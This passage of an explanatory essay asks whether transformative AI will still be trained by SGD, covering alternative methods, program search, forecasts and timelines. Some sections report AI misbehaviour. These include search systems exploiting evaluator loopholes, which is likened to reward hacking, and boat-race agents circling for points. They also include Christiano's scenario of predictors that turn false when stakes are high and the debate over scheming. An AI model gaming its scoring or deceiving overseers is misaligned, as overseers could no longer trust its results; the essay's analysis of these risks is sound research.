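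Forward-forward trains a network from random weights, with no initial training by backpropagation. In Hinton's tests it misclassified 1.36 per cent of new handwritten digits, about the same as backpropagation in comparable networks. On small colour photographs in ten categories, a network with two hidden layers misclassified 41 per cent of new images, compared with 37 per cent for backpropagation. Forward-forward's training error was about 20 per cent, while backpropagation's was zero. Forward-forward did worse here because it learned the training set less well, not because it overfitted more.

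Hinton's experiments used only small images, but related methods have been tested on larger ones. In 2023 Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues separately trained the four main blocks of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. A simple classifier using the resulting features scored 70.5 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent after ordinary training. But they used backpropagation within each block, and a different objective from Hinton's. None of the large language models whose developers have described their training used a local rule.

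Less of the evidence about SGD applies to forward-forward, even when the architecture is similar. Forward-forward trains each layer by ordinary gradient descent, so results about the implicit bias of a single layer may still apply. In matrix factorisation, however, gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions because it trains several layers together on one loss. Forward-forward gives each layer its own objective, so there is no reason to assume it has the same bias.

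### The boundary of "variant of SGD"

Whether these methods would make the SGD premise false depends on how one defines a variant of SGD. The table compares three possible definitions.

| Method | Updates the weights from backpropagated batch gradients | Follows the gradient of one objective on average | Takes small steps intended to improve a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
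| Adam and Muon | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Evolution strategies with independent noise for every weight | No | Yes, before standardising the scores | Yes |
| EGGROLL | No | Not in general | Yes |
| Forward-forward | Only within each layer | No, each layer has its own | Yes |
| Guess and Check | No | No | No |

One definition counts a method as a variant of SGD only if it uses batch gradients computed by backpropagation. Under this definition, the premise that transformative AI will be trained with SGD would be false if developers trained it entirely with evolution strategies. The definition matches how most people use the term, and most of the evidence about how SGD behaves comes from methods that satisfy it.

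Counting a method as a variant of stochastic gradient descent only if its average update is the gradient of some objective would classify methods awkwardly. It would include basic evolution strategies, whose update Sarkar and colleagues call stochastic gradient ascent, but exclude EGGROLL. Kaya and Hashemi prove that EGGROLL's average update need not be the gradient of any objective, and they construct a case in which it pushes the weights away from a peak. For a quadratic score, they show that the average update matches the gradient exactly, so the difference comes from the ways the score departs from a quadratic. The definition would also exclude Adam and Muon, because rescaling a gradient does not generally produce the gradient of another objective.

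A definition that covers any method that improves a model in small steps makes the premise much more likely to be true, but also much less informative. This definition is enough to argue that a search that builds on partial success does not sample evenly from all solutions. It cannot support Belrose and Pope's more specific claims about which functions training favours, because the methods it covers can have quite different biases.

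Developers can also combine methods. A model trained with *Kimi K2*'s recipe and then fine-tuned with evolution strategies would meet the strictest definition in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines methods within a single step. It generates answers from randomly perturbed copies of a model, rewards those that agree with the majority, and trains a central model to make the rewarded answers more likely. The last part has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning, which normally uses backpropagation, so the method probably still counts as a variant of SGD, even though it explores in the same way as evolution strategies.

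## Program search, learning in context and natural selection

SGD, evolution strategies and the forward-forward algorithm all train a network by adjusting its weights. An AI system can also improve while its weights stay fixed, by searching for better programs, picking up a task from its prompt or keeping notes. If much of a transformative system's ability came from such methods, the evidence about SGD and overfitting would apply to only part of the system.

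### Searching for programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a program from a database, along with some earlier programs and their scores.
2. Put all of these in a prompt and ask a language model to propose a change to the chosen program.
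3. Make the change and run the evaluator on the result.
4. Add the new program and its score to the database.

The database favours programs with high scores but also keeps some unusual ones, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. The evaluator can run easy tests before harder ones, which saves time on hopeless programs.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. The approach works only where a computer can grade the answer. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it to users who already have correct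 code and want that code to score better on a stated measure.

The loop does not need gradients, because it edits text and uses only scores. But the edits came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, neural networks of the kind that developers train with gradients. Novikov and colleagues found that better language models gave better results. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Gradient training therefore contributes much to the results indirectly, by determining which programs the search tries.

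Some newer systems also train the language model during the search. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes EvoTune, which updates its model by reinforcement learning on the programs found so far, and TTT-Discover, which adapts its model while working on a problem. *GAE* (2026) similarly trains its model with GRPO while searching for scientific formulas, and reports the lowest error of the methods it compared on both familiar and out-of-distribution data. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead lets the language model run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring.

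### How a search overfits

Suppose a search tries a million programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random, and keeps those that pass 10 tests. Each has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing, so about 977 pass by luck. These programs are right only half the time on new questions. With 30 tests, the expected number of lucky programs is about 0.001, so a program that passes almost certainly matches a real pattern.

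Programs that are nearly right are harder to weed out. If each of the million gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, about 27 would pass 100 tests, but only 0.0007 would be expected to pass 200. In general, if N programs each have an error rate above ε, the expected number that pass n tests is at most

N(1 − ε)^n

The number of tests needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. Searching a trillion programs takes about twice as many tests as searching a million.

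This calculation assumes that nobody used the test results to write the programs. AlphaEvolve does use them, which can make overfitting much faster. For example, suppose a program stores an answer to each of 30 yes-or-no test questions. A search that changes one answer at a time, and keeps every change that raises the score, will pass all 30 tests after at most 30 changes. Random guessing would take about a billion attempts. Building on partial success speeds up discovery, but it also speeds up memorisation unless the program is too short to hold the answers.

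Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how often this happens in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some runs used problems from programming contests, which have public tests for contestants and private ones for the final ranking. When the researchers scored the programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The sample was small, at 30 pairs of run and problem.

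Much of what these systems do is also less inventive than one would expect from their scores. The most common edit was to adjust numerical constants. On mathematical problems, the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, with 24 evaluations each. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

### What prevents overfitting in program search

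The usual protection against overfitting, as for neural networks, is to test on held-out data. Google's engineers tested the scheduling formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and measured its effect again after deployment. For a routine used in training Gemini, they collected the matrix sizes users needed, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. The routine became 23 per cent faster on average.

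They also limited the harm a bad program could do. Another system first picks out the machines that can run the job, and the scheduling formula only ranks those, so even a poor formula cannot send a job to a machine without enough memory.

Held-out tests do not help if they share a flaw with the tests used in the search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is positive at a finite set of points when the problem requires it to be positive everywhere. A program can then score well with a function that is negative between those points. Reward hacking in language models is the same kind of failure.

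A mathematical proof removes the problem because it covers every case at once. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. They scored each program on spaces of many sizes so that it had to find a general pattern. For one construction in three dimensions, two other AI systems wrote a proof and translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proofs in four dimensions were too hard for this, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

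They also found that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. With less data to fit, it seemed more likely to find a basic idea that worked for all sizes. They suggest that searching through programs instead of the mathematical objects themselves favours simplicity, because short programs can generate many elegant objects but often can't generate messy ones. This source of simplicity bias differs from those in neural networks and does not depend on gradients.

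Few developers test for overfitting so carefully. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None compared its results with a random search that used the same resources, or reported how much its results on a sealed test set varied between runs. *SeaEvo* (2026) warns that evolved programs can be brittle outside the benchmarks used to score them, and recommends human review before anyone uses them where safety matters.

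People also do much of the work before a search succeeds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scoring rules that led to valid solutions. AviS's point about selection applies here too, since the searches people report generalise partly because somebody noticed earlier failures and changed the evaluator.

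### Rules that SGD fails to learn

On some problems, program search generalises and SGD overfits. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that are short to write down but hard to learn by gradient descent. In one family, called parity, the rule picks out a few digits from a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer depends on whether an even number of them are 1.

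Suppose the string has 100 digits and the rule uses 10 of them, so there are about 17 trillion possible rules. Any wrong rule agrees with the right one on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 51 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1 per cent. A search that could check every rule would therefore need very little data.

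SGD needs far more examples because a rule that uses nine of the right digits and one wrong one does no better than chance, so the gradient contains almost no information that the rule is close. Singhal and colleagues prove that, for a version of SGD that uses gradients of limited precision, the number of fresh examples must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rules. Here that square root is about 4 million, though the exact requirement also depends on the precision and on an unspecified constant.

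Checking 17 trillion rules one by one is slow, and most problems have many more possible programs. There are about 10^21 strings of ten characters. Singhal and colleagues shorten the search by asking a pretrained language model to propose programs. They run each proposal on held-out examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. They do not use the held-out results to guide later proposals, so the calculation with a million programs applies to the final choice.

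With 200 examples, the method often recovered the exact rule for parity, recognising prime numbers and several other tasks, and the programs worked on inputs much longer than the examples. Transformers trained with SGD on the same tasks often fitted the examples but failed on new or longer inputs, as did pretrained models after fine-tuning.

The result shows that gradient training is not necessary for good generalisation and can generalise worse than program search. But it covers only tasks with short exact rules, and most of what language models do has no such rule. The search also relied heavily on gradient training. For prime numbers, the winning program used the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that probably appeared many times in the language model's training data.

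### Learning in context and from memory

When a language model learns in context, its weights do not change. The simplest case takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 4. A simplified attention layer can add up the earlier answers, weighting each by 0.2 times the product of its input and the new input. The weights are 0.8 and 1.6, and the result is

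0.8 × 3 + 1.6 × 6 = 12

One step of gradient descent gives the same answer. Here the model multiplies its input by w, which starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step moves w to 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, so the model outputs 3 × 4 = 12 for an input of 4. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that attention layers can carry out steps of this kind, and that small transformers trained on such problems learn to do something similar. It is still unclear whether large language models learn from prompts this way.

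In the example, SGD set the number 0.2, one of the network's weights, during earlier training. The network then learns that the rule is "multiply by 3" from the prompt alone, without SGD, and does not retain it after the prompt ends. SGD has shaped the network, but what the network learns from a prompt depends on a second learning process with its own inductive bias.

A model can then overfit the examples in a prompt, and its way of learning from prompts can overfit the tasks in its training data. Allan Raventós and colleagues found the second kind of overfitting in 2023, when they trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples. Transformers trained on a limited variety of problems treated each new problem as if it came from that set, while those trained on enough variety could solve problems unlike any they had seen.

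Singhal and colleagues found that learning in context, like SGD, often failed to generalise on the short rules they tested. This agrees with Reizinger and colleagues' proof that, in a simplified setting, a model with a nearly perfect test loss can still learn wrongly from long prompts. However, language models pick up many everyday tasks from a few examples, so these results do not show that learning in context usually fails.

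Stored notes extend learning in context over longer periods. AlphaEvolve's database serves this purpose by letting the language model read earlier programs and their scores while its weights stay fixed. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead. This kind of memory works imperfectly in similar systems. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and the share rose as the run went on.

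Notes can also overfit. A system that tries many strategies on a few tasks and records whichever worked can fill its memory with strategies that succeeded by luck. Developers would need to test the whole system on new tasks after it has built up a memory, because testing the original model would not detect this overfitting. The SGD premise would still be true of such a system, but we could infer little from it about what the system learned after training.

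### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of program search and ignores computing time. It considers every program that could produce a sequence of 0s and 1s and weights each n-bit program by 2^−n, as in Hubinger's coin-toss argument. It drops the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest.

Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 12 bits, and one that prints these eight digits followed by endless zeros might take 27. Both fit the data perfectly, but the first is 15 bits shorter, so it has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second.

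The method generalises whenever the data have a short explanation. Suppose a program of K bits produces the whole sequence.

1. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another.
2. Whenever the vote picks the wrong digit, at least half of the voting weight was wrong, and those programs drop out. Each mistake therefore at least halves the remaining weight.
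3. The correct program never drops out, so the remaining weight cannot fall below 2^−K.
4. There can therefore be at most K mistakes.

If K is 100, Solomonoff induction makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence. This bound is similar to the one for Guess and Check, with 2^−K replacing the probability that random weights compute the correct function.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a short program could describe the laws of some simple universe and run them until intelligent beings appear. The beings might work out that someone is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and arrange for their universe to output correct predictions for a long time, then false ones when the stakes are high. If the direct explanation of the data took 1,000 bits and this program took 900, the program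 would get 2^100 times the weight, and no amount of past data would count against it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope suggest that this speculation inspired the current literature on scheming, but they reject it as a guide to neural networks. They see no resemblance between a neural network and a method that nobody can run. They think a better comparison is with parts of the brain, such as the language areas, which do not pretend to model language in order to pursue a hidden goal.

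A good reason to dismiss Solomonoff induction is that it ignores running time. It gives a program a weight of 2^−length however long the program takes, and Christiano's scenario needs enough time to simulate a universe. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, and AlphaEvolve's evaluators can stop a program after a set time, so neither could contain such a simulation. It is a weaker objection that nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because an ideal can still explain why practical methods work. For instance, the preference for short programs helps to explain Singhal and colleagues' results.

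This rules out Christiano's scenario, but it does not refute Byrnes's argument about scheming, which requires only a system that plans well. The brain comparison does not settle Byrnes's argument either, because the language areas do a narrow job and the worry about scheming concerns systems that make plans.

### The analogy with natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI training to evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did not produce people who care above all about having descendants. It gave people appetites that used to help them survive and have children. People now satisfy those appetites with ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to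 give AI systems preferences that are similarly hard to predict, and they expect the systems to satisfy those preferences in ways their developers never wanted once they have more power.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that gradient descent has much finer control than evolution. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or at most 6 billion bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is one bit for about every 16,000 connections, so most of the detail has to come from development and experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in the network directly.

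They therefore compare evolution to training an algorithm that goes on to train a network. It would not be surprising if the final network had quirks that nobody could predict from the outer goal. Ordinary AI training seems to them more like human learning. For example, children who grow up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

Pope has answered a related argument, that AI might suddenly leap ahead as humans did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which let people keep and pass on what they learned in life. He estimates that learning within a lifetime was around a billion times more powerful than natural selection at improving behaviour, but before culture most of what each generation learned was lost. He argues that SGD has no comparable untapped source of improvement. Critics replied that they were concerned with what happens when a system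 reaches human-level ability, whichever method takes it there, and that future systems may gain many abilities by methods unlike SGD.

Belrose and Pope also draw on evolution. The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed that natural selection could not produce frogs that aim at flies, because frogs that aim at small black dots would catch just as many. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that a frog has one exact goal that selection must specify. They argue that evolution has the easier task of producing frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same is true of SGD. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it is less reassuring about AI. A frog that snaps at any black dot will fail in a place full of black pellets, much as the CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved, and transformative AI would probably create many situations that its training did not include.

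The analogy and the replies both depend on how the AI learns, and natural selection differs from SGD in more than one way.

| Process | What it changes directly | What it learns from | What can adapt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genome | Which individuals leave descendants | The brain, through experience and culture |
| SGD | Every weight | A slope for every weight | Behaviour, through prompts and notes |
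| Evolution strategies | Every weight | One score per copy of the network | Behaviour, through prompts and notes |
| AlphaEvolve | The text of a program | Scores for each program | Whatever the program itself can learn |

Barnett and colleagues' argument is strongest for a network that SGD trains directly and that learns little afterwards. Even then, adjusting every weight does not make the outcome predictable. SGD did this in the experiment where training on flawed code made a model hostile on unrelated subjects. Evolution strategies also adjust every weight, but with much less information about each.

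The analogy with evolution is stronger if an AI system does most of its learning after training. SGD would then set up a learner, as the genome does, and experience would supply much of the detail. Barnett and colleagues themselves describe this case as hard to predict. But developers could still keep training the weights on what the system does with its experience, whereas natural selection changes the genome only from one generation to the next.

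Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". The comparison with evolution cannot support so broad a claim, because it is stronger for some training methods than for others. But the reply also needs more than the premise that the AI is trained with SGD. It requires that most of the system's behaviour come from weights that SGD set directly, and a system trained with SGD could still learn most of what it knows from its prompts and notes.

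## Forecasts of whether gradient training will last

SGD's record is evidence about transformative AI only if developers still train with gradients when such AI arrives, which could be in a few years or several decades. No one seems to have published a forecast of whether they will. Surveys, prediction markets and safety reports mostly cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and whether "current approaches" will lead to it. Someone who doubts that current approaches will lead to AGI may still expect developers to train it with gradients.

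### The nearest forecasts

The closest forecast comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its question *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used* stood at 74 per cent in October 2025. The answer will be "yes" if the method that sets the AGI's weights involves backpropagation, and "no" if developers instead use evolution strategies, local error signals or something new. A system pretrained with backpropagation and fine-tuned with evolution strategies would presumably count as a "yes". Only about seven people seem to have traded, so the forecast is very weak evidence.

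Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44 per cent in February 2026. If both markets concern the same system and any transformer would be trained with backpropagation, transformers account for 44 of the 74 percentage points for backpropagation, and other architectures account for the other 30. Other architectures have a 56 per cent chance in total, so the prices imply a 54 per cent chance (30/56) of backpropagation if the first AGI is not a transformer. This figure is only a rough guide because the markets define AGI differently, but it shows that someone can expect the transformer to be replaced and still expect backpropagation to be used.

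A much larger survey is often cited as evidence that AI needs a new approach. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). According to TechSpot, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two thirds of respondents worked in academia.

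The survey question covers all current approaches, not just language models, but it does not mention training methods. A researcher who expects AGI to need a new architecture trained with Adam would answer "unlikely" and still accept the SGD premise. According to The Decoder's summary, the panel identified weaknesses including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events. Gradient training may be responsible for some of these, but the survey had no question about this.

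Safety researchers usually state the SGD premise as an assumption, if they mention it at all. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans and assume that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. Large-scale evolution strategies would fit this definition. Their examples of a real break from the paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains.

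Their assumption is therefore weaker than the SGD premise. Elsewhere they limit their scope to capabilities that come from "learning via gradient descent", and leave for later the risks from systems that form new concepts in context. They do this to prioritize their work rather than to forecast how AI will be trained. They also say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

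### What the critics would use instead

Several well-known critics of language models are now building alternatives, some of which would still use SGD. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes the main alternatives.

While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop and what an action will change. His preferred design, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of each word or pixel. LeCun does not propose to give up gradients, and in a 2022 paper on this programme he asked how machines could reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning. Even if he is right about language models, transformative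 AI could easily still be trained with SGD.

The same holds for David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. His model for this is AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and learning from those games by gradient descent.

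Silver's approach would still train AI with SGD but could make it less safe. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human text pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can adjust. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, agents in a boat race went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course.

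Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has doubts about gradient descent itself. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that when several solutions fit the training data, nothing in gradient descent makes a network find one that generalises well. He thinks researchers adjust the system until it does. His objection resembles AviS's but goes further. His claim is too strong if taken literally, because gradient descent provably favours some solutions over others in linear models. But he is right that nothing guarantees the favoured solution suits the problem.

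Sutton also has experimental evidence that gradient descent struggles when learning never stops. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two types of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear model. To counter this, they kept resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. They concluded in 2024 that gradient descent alone is not enough for continual learning. However, their method still uses backpropagation for all the other updates, so it would probably count as a variant of SGD.

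François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, wants to move further from SGD. His company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. Neural networks would guide the search, much as language models propose programs in AlphaEvolve. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs similarly wants to combine a language model with a symbolic system whose concepts can change after training. Gradients would train part of such a system, but evidence about SGD would have little bearing on the programs or concepts the system finds.

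The other two critics leave the training method open. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that the age of scaling is giving way to another age of research. He told Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours for programming contests and is less suited to other work than a talented student who practised for 100. He did not say that gradients cause the problem, and he did not reveal his own approach.

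In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI" instead of language models. This would be a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, so it is unclear how much it would resemble SGD. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that no change to the later stages of training could make a language model learn continually in the full sense.

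Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat strong players at the video game StarCraft II but could not adapt to maps outside its training. If Sublime is right, AGI will probably need something other than SGD. But he wrote in 2023 about systems much less capable than today's, and narrow game-playing systems are weak evidence about what deep networks in general can do.

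### Reasons for gradient training to persist

Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss for every weight with a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Measuring the same slopes by changing one weight at a time would take about a trillion forward passes per batch for a model the size of Kimi K2. Evolution strategies avoid this by estimating the slopes, but the noise in those estimates is a serious handicap when training a model from scratch.

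Developers have also built their software, equipment and skills around current methods. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the cost of training leading systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. They argue that companies would be reluctant to abandon this investment for an unproven method, especially while the current one keeps improving. They also know of no alternative that is close to competitive.

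This argument gives more reason to expect neural networks to last than to expect backpropagation to last. Evolution strategies run on the same graphics processors and can train the same architectures, so a company could switch to them without replacing its data centres. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs increase the incentive to find cheaper methods. Their strongest point is that there is no mature competitor, although they accept that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past.

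In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The comparison with the brain gives less support to SGD, because neuroscientists have found no clear evidence that the brain uses backpropagation. The brain may therefore show that general intelligence is possible without backpropagation.

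Alexander's list of AI landmarks contains better evidence. He counts three since modern deep learning took off around 2010: the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Developers kept using gradients through all three changes, so a breakthrough large enough to count as a new paradigm could leave the training method unchanged.

### Reasons for developers to replace it

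A shortage of data could push developers towards methods that learn from fewer examples. According to Transformer, a learner driver may need only 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. But a study that Shah and colleagues cite concludes that there will probably be enough data, including images and video, for a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's.

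Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling was largest when there were few examples, so scarce data would not necessarily count against SGD. Developers can also generate more data or use more reinforcement learning, and both usually rely on gradients. Program search needs far less data for problems with short exact rules, but learning to drive doesn't seem to be one of those problems.

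Continual learning may be a stronger reason for training methods to change. Developers currently fix a model's weights before release, so anything the model learns at work has to be stored in its prompt or notes. They could keep applying gradient updates after release, but the model might forget older skills or lose the ability to learn new ones, as in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that companies have had little commercial reason to solve this, because they release a new model every few months and each customer would need a separate copy. They would have more reason to solve it if progress between releases slowed.

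AI systems could also find a better training method themselves, and an earlier search gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search over programs to discover Lion, an optimiser that moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by its averaged gradients. Lion is a variant of SGD, but the search was unlikely to find anything else because every candidate program received the gradients as an input.

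The other search, AutoML-Zero, did not have this limitation. Esteban Real and colleagues built it in 2020 to assemble whole learning methods from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. This suggests that gradients are a natural solution and not just a habit of human researchers, although the networks were tiny. A more capable search might find something better that people have missed.

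Automated research could also speed up any move away from SGD. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will improve AI, and that the improved systems will do so even faster. A few years could then bring as many new methods as several past decades, so an early date for transformative AI would be weaker evidence than it seems that SGD will still be used to train it.

### How long methods last

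Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In the version he uses, a method that has lasted T years has a probability of

T/(T + t)

of lasting at least another t years. The chance of replacement therefore reaches 25 per cent after T/3 years and 50 per cent after T years. Language models based on transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so he gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 16 years earlier, the figure is about five years.

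The same formula gives estimates for gradient training, but they depend heavily on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting to 2035 | Chance of lasting to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951, Robbins and Monro's method | 75 years | 89% | 76% |
| 1986, backpropagation becomes widely known | 40 years | 82% | 63% |
| 2012, a deep network wins a major image recognition contest | 14 years | 61% | 37% |

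The formula assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a method's lifetime. This assumption relies on the principle of indifference, which has the same weakness here as in the case of Bertrand's chords. The middle row seems the most relevant, since it counts from when researchers began to use backpropagation widely in neural networks. Its estimate is still only a starting point, because it doesn't account for the lack of a mature alternative or the growth in AI research.

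Alexander also argues that change could be quick once it starts. Companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling works, but if it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, then immediately give the best one enormous computing power. If so, a long period in which everyone uses SGD is weaker evidence about the following few years than it seems.

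### Combining the method with the date

The probability of the SGD premise depends on when transformative AI arrives, because developers have more time to replace SGD if it arrives late. For a set of periods that do not overlap,

P(SGD) = Σ P(arrival in period) × P(SGD | arrival in period)

where both the arrival probabilities and the result assume that transformative AI arrives at some point. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by 2035 and a 40 per cent chance that it arrives later. If the chance that developers use SGD is 95 per cent in the early case and 70 per cent in the late one, the total is

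60% × 95% + 40% × 70% = 57% + 28% = 85%

The next table varies the timeline and adds a more sceptical view of SGD. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of arrival by 2035 | SGD at 95% if early, 70% if late | SGD at 85% if early, 40% if late |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| 60% | 85% | 67% |
| 20% | 75% | 49% |

In the middle column, the total stays between 70 and 95 per cent whatever the timeline, and moving ten points of probability from late to early arrival raises the total by only 2.5 points. People with very different timelines can therefore nearly agree about the SGD premise, provided they agree that SGD would probably still be in use decades from now.

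The date and the method are not independent, however. Transformative AI might arrive late because gradient training was not enough to produce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance that gradient training is enough and that developers use it if it is. Suppose also that transformative AI arrives by 2035 with a probability of 70 per cent if gradient training is enough and 20 per cent if something else is needed. The chance of early arrival is then

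80% × 70% + 20% × 20% = 60%

and gradient training accounts for 56 of those 60 points, or 93 per cent. Of the 40 points for late arrival it accounts for only 24, or 60 per cent. Here the chance of SGD falls with a late arrival even though nobody has assumed that methods go out of date. A long delay would itself be evidence that SGD was not enough.

### Short and long timelines

Published timelines vary widely, partly because they forecast different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near the short end. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027, but it is not a median forecast. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that a system matching the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030, but they stress the uncertainty.

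In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

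Neither forecast is about transformative AI itself. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did while remaining worse than good professionals in a few occupations, so transformative AI may arrive before the institute's dates. Automated AI research could also come some time before it affects the wider economy.

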